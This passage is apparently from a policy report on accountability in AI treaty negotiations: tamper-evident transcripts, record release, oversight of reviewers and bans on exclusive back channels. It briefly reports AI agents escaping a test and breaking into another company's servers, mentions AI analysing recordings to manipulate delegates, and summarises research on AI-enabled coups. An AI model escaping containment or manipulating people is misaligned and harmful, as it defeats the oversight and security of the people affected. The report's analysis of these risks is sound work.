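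Two months later, in an amendment of 27 April 2026, the companies removed the panel's apparent purpose. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft's summary of the new terms does not mention the panel. Willison and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

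In September 2026 OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Under the previous year's terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. Now such a claim seems to have no effect on what either company owes the other.

The change made sense for the companies, since a fixed date is easier to enforce than a disputed scientific judgement. But the public lost what might have been an independent verdict on a claim that matters to everyone. If a treaty relies on a review panel, the parties should not be able to abolish the panel without approval from the bodies that ratified the treaty.

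### Contact with outside reviewers

Reviewers depend on insiders to tell them where to look. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to protect that contact without letting insiders share anything they like.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". About two weeks later the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

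OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific violations.

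The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies.

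Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence. The company has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, and a real leak could help rivals or hackers. But even justified dismissals can frighten other employees if they don't know what the offence was. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the case as evidence of the danger of letting companies police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). The case is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI meant to punish contact with METR.

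OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but said that the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment.

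The approved list protects secrets, but it could also stop an employee from raising an unwelcome concern in confidence. A treaty could address this by letting any member of a delegation or its staff speak to the reviewers without telling their superiors. The reviewers would have security clearance and would face penalties for leaks. The charter would list the few subjects that are off limits, and an outside panel would have to hear the evidence before anyone lost their job over such a conversation. These rules need to exist before a crisis. According to the three researchers, OpenAI was still developing its policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way.

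## Preserved transcripts

Preserving a raw record of the talks lets reviewers check who proposed each clause, which offers a delegation turned down and what the other side actually said. Negotiators who know that someone may read the record also have a reason to prepare well and behave honestly.

### What to keep

Participants usually write their own summaries, which leave out whatever the author missed, forgot or preferred to hide. Much of what historians know about Bunau-Varilla's conversations with Hay comes from Bunau-Varilla's memoir. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 met in secret, and James Madison revised his notes of it for decades. Even an honest summary can be too vague. Bessent gave two versions of the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI, and outsiders have no record that would settle which one the presidents agreed to.

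| Material | What it can reveal | What to keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or video | Exact words, tone and interruptions | Start and end times, names of everyone present |
| Interpreters' notes | Whether both sides heard the same thing | Audio in both languages |
| Drafts | Who added or removed a phrase | Author and time of every change |
| Messages and call logs | Offers and deadlines between meetings | Messages from personal phones as well as official ones |
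| AI conversation logs | What a model advised or proposed | Model version, settings, hidden instructions, documents supplied and tools used |

Interpreters write their notes in private shorthand as an aid to memory, so the notes are a poor substitute for an audio recording. But they may be the only record of a meeting between two leaders, and a leader can take them from the interpreter, as Trump reportedly did after meeting Vladimir Putin in 2017.

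AI logs need to include more than a question and an answer, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Suppose a delegation asks a model five times whether a proposed limit is safe, gets four noes and one yes, and reports only the yes. Reviewers would need the complete log to discover the other four answers.

A full record also lets principals compare what the counterpart told different people. Prasad wants any powerful intelligence to have a "preserved and contestable longitudinal record" of its claims, inconsistencies and corrections before anyone trusts it with a civilisation's future. The same method works on human counterparts. If a company tells one ministry that an inspection would take a day and another that it would take a month, neither ministry can spot the contradiction without knowing what the other was told.

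### A record that nobody can quietly alter

Whoever stores a record may later want to change it. A *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, makes changes detectable. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

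In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the hash of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose a record has 500 entries and its keeper rewrites entry 40. This changes hash 40, which changes hash 41, and so on up to hash 500. Anyone who wrote down the original hash 500 can recalculate the chain and see that the last hash no longer matches.

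A keeper with the only copy could recalculate all the later hashes in less than a second, so other people need to hold the latest hash. Each evening, both delegations, a court and a neutral archive could sign and store that day's final hash. It could also be printed in a newspaper. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing hashes of its customers' records in the classified advertisements of The New York Times.

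The custodians also need full copies of the record, encrypted if necessary, because a hash can reveal a change but can't restore the lost words. In 1973 investigators found an 18½-minute gap in one of President Richard Nixon's White House tapes, and nobody has recovered the missing conversation.

To check one entry in a chain, a reader has to recalculate every later hash, which means seeing all the later entries. A *Merkle tree*, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids this. The custodians hash every entry, join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair. They repeat this with the results until a single hash, the *root*, remains, and then publish it.

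In a record with eight entries, A to H, a custodian can prove that C belongs by supplying C and three hashes: the hash of D, the hash for the pair AB and the hash for the group EFGH. The reader hashes C and combines the result with D's hash to get the hash for CD. Combining that with the hash for AB gives the hash for ABCD, and combining that with the hash for EFGH gives the root. If this root matches the published one, C is in the record and nobody has altered it since publication.

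Doubling the length of the record adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, less than a short email. Web browsers already rely on Merkle trees to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and those logs are far longer than the record of any negotiation.

This method also lets custodians release one exchange and prove that it is original while the rest stays sealed. But short entries need extra protection. If entry D contains only "yes" or "no", an outsider who receives its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Custodians can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

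### What the hashes do not prove

A matching hash does not prove that the original entry was true. If a note-taker writes that a minister accepted inspections when the minister refused, the chain will preserve the lie. Someone could also generate fake audio with AI and enter it as a real recording. Each side should therefore make its own recording and exchange hashes before leaving the room, so that neither can substitute a fake later. But two negotiators who agree to hide something can still produce matching false records.

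Hashes also do not prove that the record is complete. Consecutive numbering exposes a deleted entry, but not a conversation that nobody entered. Custodians can look for such conversations by comparing the record with calendars, phone bills and visitor logs, which might reveal an unrecorded dinner but not what the guests discussed.

### The Pfizer text messages

The European Commission's purchase of Covid vaccines shows how a record can disappear without anyone altering an archive. In April 2021 The New York Times reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged calls and texts with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, for a month while they negotiated a contract for up to 1.8 billion doses.

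In May 2022, Matina Stevi, a journalist at the newspaper, requested all the pair's text messages since the start of 2021 (Patrin, 2025). The Commission replied that it had none. It said von der Leyen had not kept the messages and that they did not count as EU documents under the transparency rules (Cyprus Mail, *EU transparency in question after court ruling*, 2025).

The Commission's rules made this outcome likely. They required staff to register only documents with "important information which is not short-lived", according to Access Info (2025), an open-government campaign group. In effect, the people closest to a conversation could decide that it was too unimportant to keep, and nobody registered the texts.

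The EU's General Court annulled the refusal on 14 May 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Access to documents* (2025). EU courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says a document does not exist, but the presumption was overturned here because von der Leyen and Bourla had both told the newspaper about their contacts. The Commission then had to explain why it could not find the messages, and the court held that it had not done so plausibly, according to Irish Legal News' *EU General Court*. The Commission's answers rested on assumptions or on details that kept changing, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Secret' text messages between von der Leyen and Pfizer CEO* reported. The Commission had not made clear whether anyone had deleted the texts or whether von der Leyen had changed phones.

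The judgment could not restore the messages. The Commission did not appeal, and in July 2025 it gave a fuller answer. It said von der Leyen's chief of staff had looked at the texts in 2021 and concluded that they only arranged calls and did not need registering. Von der Leyen had since replaced the phone. If this is correct, the texts contained little, but they would still have shown how often the two spoke. There is no public record of what they said in the calls.

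In a related dispute over the contracts, the General Court ruled in July 2024 that the Commission had wrongly withheld parts of them, along with the names of the negotiators who had declared that they had no conflicts of interest. By June 2026 the Commission was facing final defeat in the dispute, according to ntv's *EU-Kommission droht Niederlage im Streit um Corona-Verträge* (2026). EU prosecutors are also investigating the vaccine purchases. By late October, von der Leyen had not given them a statement in person, according to a Politico report cited in Kundić's *Šefica EPPO-a na odlasku teško optužila von der Leyen* (2026).

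The rule for treaty negotiators should reverse the Commission's default. Negotiators' phones would automatically copy every message to the archive, and an archivist, not the negotiator, would decide what to discard.

### When to release the record

**Immediate release** lets principals object while the text can still change, but it also shows the counterpart how much they would concede. Suppose a delegation asks to inspect every site with more than 100 advanced chips but would settle for a threshold of 1,000. If the transcript of its strategy meeting comes out the next day, the counterpart will offer 1,000 and refuse to go lower. Immediate release therefore works best for material that both sides have already seen, such as the drafts they exchange.

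**Delayed release** protects bargaining positions until they no longer matter. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts after five years and the Bank of England some after eight, while the European Central Bank keeps its full minutes closed for 30. A long delay gives older negotiators little reason to worry about their reputations. If an agreement allowed an irreversible change, the release would also come too late to prevent it.

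A **sealed record with a right of inspection** is one that named people can read before the vote. During talks on a trade deal between the EU and the United States, European legislators could read negotiating texts in guarded rooms, but could not bring phones or make copies. Legislators may not learn much from a technical clause they can't discuss with an expert, so they should be able to bring advisers with security clearance.

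The right of inspection is of little use if one custodian can refuse to open the file. A technique called *secret sharing* can split the encryption key among seven custodians so that any four can unlock the record, while three together learn nothing. An outsider would have to capture four custodians either to open the record early or to keep it closed. If each custodian has an independent 20% chance of being captured, as in the earlier examples, the chance that at least four are captured is about 3.3%.

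These rules can be combined. Reviewers and a legislative committee could inspect everything during the talks, all legislators could see the rejected offers before they vote, and the public could read the rest a few years later. In the earlier example, a negotiator got 20 units when 60 were available. Readers of the transcript would see this if the counterpart had offered more, but not if the negotiator had never asked for more.

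### How records affect a treaty's meaning

Governments may also use the record years later, when they disagree about what a clause means. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 then lets them consult the preparatory work, such as drafts and minutes, and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. They may use this material to confirm that reading, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

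The treaty's text may not settle whether a "new" training run can start from a finished model, the loophole described earlier. A tribunal could then consult the transcript, which might show that both delegations had discussed the loophole and meant to forbid it. Without a shared record, a drafter can claim to know what everyone intended, as Bunau-Varilla did when he told Panama what its treaty meant.

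When the record of a meeting is sparse, participants can later disagree about whether they made a binding agreement. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to sign a binding agreement, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes were binding.

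The court had to decide whether Qatar could bring the case alone. An earlier draft had said that either party could do so, and Bahrain had insisted on changing this to "the two parties". In 1995 the court nevertheless decided that the final text let Qatar proceed. It treated the drafting history with caution because the judges had drafts and an amendment but no account of the discussion. Judge Stephen Schwebel dissented, arguing that the change of wording showed the opposite intention. A transcript might have shown whether Qatar understood and accepted Bahrain's reason for the change.

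Negotiators who know about Article 32 may also plant statements in the record. A delegate could remark late in a long session that the limit obviously does not cover military models, and hope nobody objects. The parties should therefore agree at the start that silence does not count as consent to another side's interpretation.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how publication changes a discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks, though only 12 vote at any time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed nobody kept a word-for-word record afterwards. In October 1993, when Congress was pressing for more openness, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all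 along.

The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the rule to new ones. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could now compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they expected to be read.

Meade (2005) read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this data to test whether members who care about their careers disagree less when outsiders can read the debate. They found that dissent fell after 1993. The working-paper version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports an effect on opinions about both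 current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted voting members' dissents in the same data, leaving out 1993:

| Voting members | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 |
| of which by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
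| Votes against Greenspan's proposal | 35 | 13 |

The share of opinions that disagreed with Greenspan fell from about 15% to 8%. But over the same period, President Bill Clinton appointed new governors and the economy was recovering from a recession, so a simple comparison of the two periods can't separate their effects from that of publication.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, separated the effect of publication from that of economic change by comparing newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy affects everyone at the same meeting. The researchers followed the 19 members serving in late 1993, from four years before the discovery to four years after it, and used software to sort their words by topic.

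Publication seems to have made newcomers prepare more. Members prepare in advance for the discussion of the economy. In that discussion, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues call this the *discipline* effect.

Newcomers became more cautious in the policy discussion, which Greenspan opened with a proposal. Compared with the same veterans, they made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions. They kept to a narrower set of topics, and their estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan rose by 3.5%. These changes are called the *conformity* effect. The percentages are relative to average behaviour before publication.

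Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring whose topics other members took up later, much as a search engine ranks a page by the links to it. Newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose by 0.8% to 5.5%, depending on the method, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. When they repeated the main tests with a false starting date of October 1990, they found no similar pattern.

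This is good evidence that publication changed how people spoke, but weaker evidence that it improved decisions. Greenspan might have taken up a newcomer's topic without learning anything from it, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that monetary policy got better. When they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, they found no statistically significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

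Conformity could be a bigger problem in treaty talks than at the Fed. Fed officials share a legal mandate and do not bargain with an opponent, while treaty negotiators have to make concessions that may look like weakness to readers at home.

### Private talks, performances and bribes

Publishing a discussion can lead people to hold the real one elsewhere. Governors' spoken disagreements fell by 71% after 1993, compared with 29% for the regional presidents. Swank and colleagues suggest that the governors, who all worked in Washington, had started to settle their differences before the meeting. The board met on Monday, a day before the official meeting, without the regional presidents. They quote Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who described this Monday meeting as a much truer exchange of ideas.

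In Swank and colleagues' model, publication changes nothing if everyone joins the private meeting. If only some do, they may decide without hearing what the others know. But private talks can't explain everything that happened at the Fed, because the differences between newcomers and veterans were larger when Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors from their analysis.

The United Nations Security Council holds formal meetings in public and keeps verbatim records of them, but since the 1970s it has done much of its bargaining in closed consultations with no official record. A ban on unrecorded talks would be hard to enforce because delegates can always meet privately. A more realistic rule would require delegates to log every private contact and would give no legal weight to promises made outside the record.

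Publication may also lead delegates to reject a sensible compromise because they want readers to see them standing firm. Private records can show people's views more accurately. Meade cites research showing that US Supreme Court justices in the late 1800s dissented in 40% of votes at their private conferences but only 9% of official decisions.

The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debated freely on one day and read out prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts only of the second day, to preserve both free debate and a public record. This followed a review by Kevin Warsh, whom Trump nominated in January 2026 to lead the Fed. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed too. A treaty delegation could likewise publish its formal statements after a delay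 and let only inspectors see the records of its exploratory discussions, though delegates would have to trust that those records would stay sealed to everyone else.

Recorded votes create a different danger by letting an outsider check how each delegate voted, which the nearly free bribe for decisive votes requires. Sealing the record may not prevent this, because a delegate could prove their vote by showing the outsider their own entry, its random number and the 20 hashes that link it to the published root (the Merkle proof). Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem either, since a company could promise to pay in five years.

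The principals could avoid creating such receipts by recording the arguments but keeping the ballot secret, though they would then find it harder to hold individual delegates to account.

The recordings would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate the delegates. An AI system could quickly analyse hundreds of hours of audio to learn how each delegate responds to praise, deadlines and threats. The custodians should therefore keep the audio offline and give inspectors written transcripts, unless an inspector has a specific reason to hear a passage.

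## Bans on exclusive personal access

A transcript is of little use if only the negotiator knows that a conversation took place. *Exclusive access* means that only one person or a small group deals with the counterpart or uses a powerful AI system.

When two sides communicate only through an intermediary, the intermediary controls what each believes the other said. Suppose a government wants a low limit on AI training but would accept up to 100 units, and its counterpart would accept any limit of 40 or more. The intermediary tells the government that the counterpart won't go below 95, and tells the counterpart that 95 is the government's preferred figure. Both sign at 95, and the government never learns that it could have had 40. Anyone who had heard both conversations could have exposed the lie. Even an honest intermediary may misunderstand an offer, and nobody else would be able to notice.

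### Rules on private contact

The simplest rule requires two officials at every meeting with the counterpart. If each has an independent 20% chance of being captured, as in the earlier examples, there is a 4% chance that both are. The second official needs to report to a different superior, or the first may order them to keep quiet.

Each side should also bring its own interpreter and a separate note-taker. An interpreter who works for the other side has no duty to point out a mistake that favours it. Negotiators should record every private contact, including phone calls and dinners, within a day in the log described earlier.

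US law goes further when a federal agency makes a formal decision after a hearing, much as a court would. Once the agency announces the hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act bars interested outsiders and the officials deciding the case from discussing its merits privately. An official who has such a conversation must put a summary on the public record so that the other parties can answer it. The agency can rule against a party that knowingly broke the ban. People may still ask about the timetable, and the ban does not cover most ordinary rule-making.

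Treaty negotiators can't work under a complete ban on private conversations, because they often need to explore an idea before offering it formally. But they could adopt a duty to write up any such conversation for the rest of the delegation.

### The SALT back channel

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first US-Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles. Gerard Smith led the American delegation, which met the Soviets in Helsinki and Vienna from November 1969. The United States wanted to limit both offensive missiles and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, while the Soviet Union preferred to start with ABMs alone.

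On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, privately offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a compromise. The two countries would limit ABMs and freeze the building of new land-based missiles. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* uses Nixon's secret tapes to trace what followed. Nixon and Kissinger hid the channel from Smith, from the secretary of state, William Rogers, and from the defense secretary, Melvin Laird. In February Nixon made a vague remark to Rogers about "writing a letter or something", and later cited it as proof that he had consulted Rogers.

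The secret nearly came out in May, when the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, began describing a very similar deal to Smith, once for five hours on a boat trip. Smith took it for a new Soviet offer. A telephone transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows Kissinger complaining to Dobrynin that he now had to help draft Smith's reply. He couldn't correct Smith's mistake because "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer, and Kissinger couldn't tell whether Moscow was confused or trying to bypass the president.

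Kissinger told Smith about the channel on 19 May, the day before the two governments announced the deal. Smith recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he thought the result was good but the drafting imprecise. Kissinger agreed to try one correction but said he had no room for others. Smith replied that he could not take responsibility for the wording. Rogers was upset, and told a White House aide that he did not need to be involved but did need to be informed.

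The channel also let the Soviets pressure the official delegation. A year later they used it to complain that Smith's team was too slow, and Kissinger (1972) passed the complaint on to Smith and asked him to finish within five days.

### What happened to the terms

Nixon and Kissinger flew to Moscow in May 1972 to complete the agreements, while Smith's delegation stayed in Helsinki. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a classified history by State Department historians, examined the summit. Several of the problems it describes arose because those who understood the details were not the ones making the deal.

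Submarine missiles caused the most trouble. For reasons the historians could not establish, Kissinger did not press Dobrynin to include them in the 1971 understanding, so the two sides had to negotiate them for much of the following year. When Kissinger suggested letting the Soviets have more submarines than the United States, Dobrynin could not see why the Americans were so eager for an unequal deal and asked what the "angle" was. The final ceilings were 950 missiles for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States. Smith had advised leaving submarine missiles out rather than accepting a poor deal. Kissinger replied that without a limit the Soviets could build 80 submarines in five years instead of 62, though many analysts later thought 80 was too high.

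In Moscow, Nixon and Kissinger proposed that neither side should enlarge its missiles or their silos by more than 15%. They had not meant to halt the Minuteman III, a new American missile that carried several warheads, but Smith's military adviser in Helsinki saw at once that the limit would do so. Smith warned Kissinger, and the Soviets soon withdrew their own offer on missile size anyway. Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the talks, told the National Security Archive that not limiting multiple warheads was an important failure of SALT, so halting the missile might have done some good.

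The 15% limit on silos survived, but it was looser than it looked. Making a round silo 15% wider increases its volume by about 32%, because 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.32. According to the historians, Kissinger did not realise this at the time, though he knew the Soviets were planning a larger missile that would fit.

Nixon also refused to use a State Department interpreter, because the department would have received a record of every conversation. The only other person at his first meeting with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was a Soviet interpreter, who wrote the record of it. On the last day the Soviets insisted on signing that evening, and the delegations were still finishing the text on their way to Moscow. The signed copies contained errors, so Nixon and Brezhnev signed corrected ones in private the next day.

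It is harder to say how much better the agreements would have been without the channel. Garthoff believes the delegations could have reached a similar result if Nixon had let them explore the same ideas. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the delegate Paul Nitze, concludes that Kissinger disregarded legitimate concerns and that his interventions led to shortcuts, but does not blame him entirely, since no two countries had signed such a pact before. The Reagan Library study attributes some of the most criticised features, including the lack of limits on multiple warheads, to wider American policy rather than to the summit. It also leaves open whether any agreement would have been reached without the channel.

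### Kissinger's defence

Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, denies that he negotiated alone. He estimates that at least 90% of the SALT negotiations went through the normal system, in which a committee of officials from several departments met more than fifty times during Nixon's first term to prepare positions. By his account, when the delegations or the American departments were deadlocked, Nixon chose one of the options the departments had already studied, and Kissinger took it to Dobrynin through the private channel. Later presidents kept to the limits on offensive weapons even after they formally expired.

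He also argues that secrecy within the government made agreement easier. As long as officials did not know about the channel, they had a reason to be flexible, because nobody wanted the blame for failure. Once they knew that Kissinger would settle deadlocks, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions.

Kissinger's 90% may be a fair measure of the work, but the other 10% included the most important decisions. The committees could study options in advance but could not check a formula that Nixon and Brezhnev improvised in Moscow.

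Kissinger and Dobrynin took their own notes, and both said they never had a problem over what either had said. Yet Kissinger concedes that Dobrynin reported warnings he does not remember and that their records of some telephone calls differ. He may still be right that they understood each other. Communication suffered more between Kissinger and his own side. U.S. State Department editors found that his exchanges with Smith often show "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding". Kissinger accepts that the "procedural and human cost was high", and says the arrangement was a product of unique circumstances and "not a precedent for the future".

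### Trump's meetings with Putin

President Donald Trump met President Vladimir Putin in Hamburg in July 2017, with Rex Tillerson, then US secretary of state, present. Afterwards Trump took his interpreter's notes and told the interpreter not to discuss the meeting with other officials, according to current and former US officials quoted in *Trump has concealed details of his face-to-face encounters with Putin* (2019), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two officials learned this when they asked the interpreter for more detail than Tillerson had given.

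Tillerson told reporters that Trump had pressed Putin more than once during the meeting about Russian interference in the 2016 US election, but the interpreter would say only that Putin had denied it and that Trump had replied, "I believe you." Both accounts could be true, but nobody else could check them without the notes. At a dinner during the same conference, the two presidents also spoke at length with only Putin's interpreter present.

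Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin talked for two hours in Helsinki in July 2018 with only their interpreters present. Reporters saw Trump's interpreter, Marina Gross, leave with pages of notes, but several officials said they never got a reliable account of the meeting. Some members of Congress wanted to make Gross testify. Others objected that this would violate an interpreter's impartial role, and she never testified. A separate note-taker would have avoided the need to seek an account from an interpreter.

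The same officials said that the US government had no detailed record, even in classified files, of Trump's face-to-face conversations with Putin at five locations over two years. They sometimes had to rely on intelligence about how the Kremlin had reacted. The archivist Svetlana Savranskaya suggested in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Russians know exactly what Putin and Trump talked about* (2019) that historians might one day have the Russian record but not the American one. If so, Russia could misquote Trump to his own officials, who would have no notes to contradict it.

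White House press secretary Sarah Sanders called the report "outrageously inaccurate", according to SBS's *'Insulting': Trump rejects reports he 'concealed' details of Putin meeting*, and a spokesman said that Tillerson had fully briefed other officials immediately after the Hamburg meeting. Trump said, "I'm not keeping anything under wraps" (Alabama Public Radio, *Trump Says He's 'Not Keeping Anything Under Wraps,' About Meetings With Putin*, 2019). WHYY's *Trump, following explosive news reports, denies he worked for Russia* reported that he also said he knew nothing about what had happened to the notes. Allies explained that he found it easier to build a rapport with Putin without subordinates present, and that leaks early in his presidency had embarrassed him.

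Newspapers had indeed published leaks of what Trump told Russian officials in the Oval Office in 2017, including his description of the FBI director he had just fired as a "nut job". None of this shows that Trump promised Putin anything improper. But his own government would have struggled to find out if he had, or to check the claim if Putin later said so.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the Oslo talks

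Private channels have also helped to end conflicts. On 27 October 1962, with Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy said that if the Soviets withdrew the missiles, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove its own missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as the Soviets kept the removal secret. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles.

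A public offer would have looked as if the United States was giving up an ally's defences under threat, and a formal negotiation might have taken weeks. The offer was also simple enough for one person to remember, unlike a formula for missile silos. President Kennedy had settled it beforehand with a small group of advisers, so although Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone, several people knew what he was supposed to say. But the secrecy led most Americans to believe for years that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, which was a dangerous lesson because the two sides had in fact made a bargain.

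The Oslo talks began in 1993 when two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, met officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Norway. Israeli law had banned such contacts until that January. Official negotiations in Washington, where each side had to defend its public positions, had stalled. In Norway, both sides could explore concessions and deny the talks if they failed. By September, Israel and the PLO had recognised each other and signed a declaration on Palestinian self-government.

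The Israeli government brought in more people as the talks became serious. A senior diplomat, Uri Savir, took over in May, and a lawyer, Joel Singer, joined soon after and insisted on changes to a draft he considered badly flawed. But the Palestinian delegates in Washington did not know about the Norwegian talks. They had been demanding a halt to Israeli settlements, which the declaration did not include. The PLO negotiators in Norway may have judged that they could not get a halt, but the people who cared most about the issue had no chance to argue for one.

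### Keeping a channel private but shared

Both channels were hidden from the public, though several officials on each side knew about them. A government can therefore keep talks confidential without leaving them to one person, although each extra person might leak.

Suppose each person who knows about a channel has a 3% chance of leaking and, if they see the draft, a 50% chance of spotting a serious mistake in it. If these chances are independent:

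| People who know | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone spots the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 3 | 9% | 88% |
| 5 | 14% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% |

Most of the benefit of sharing access comes from the first few people, while each additional person increases the risk of a leak. Those given access need different expertise, because five diplomats might all miss the problem with the silos. A reasonable list would include the head of the official delegation, a technical expert, a lawyer and a record-keeper who reports to someone else.

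The principals, not the person who runs the channel, should choose these people. Kissinger once sent Smith the gist of Dobrynin's ideas on submarine missiles and asked for his reaction, adding that the information had "gone to no one else" (Kissinger, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Kissinger got one expert's advice on the points he chose to share, but Smith could not warn him about anything he left out.

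A president can ignore such a list, as Nixon and Trump could have done. A legislature can't easily stop a head of government from talking privately to another, but it can refuse to ratify an agreement until it receives a log of all contacts and an account of each from someone else who was there. This works only for agreements that need the legislature's approval. The requirement would also have made the Cuban bargain much harder, so it would need an emergency exception that allows a short delay in reporting.

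### Sole access to the most capable AI systems

An AI system that only a few people can use could give them an advantage over everyone they negotiate with. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines an extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. One of its three main risk factors is exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Many groups with such systems could keep each other in check, but if only one group had them, it could plan better than its opponents and find weaknesses they could not see.

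Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to AI to become concentrated both between projects and within them. Between projects, training costs are rising, a government might merge several companies' efforts into one, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Within a project, a company may restrict a dangerous model to a few staff, while its chief executive demands full use of it. Once AI systems can do the research, the company may also need few human researchers, so fewer people would know what its best model can do.

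They propose sharing the most powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, and telling outsiders what the models can do and how the company uses its computing power. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Davidson told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that the danger comes from controlling powerful AI while denying opponents anything similar. A legislature or court with a comparable system would therefore be harder to outmanoeuvre.

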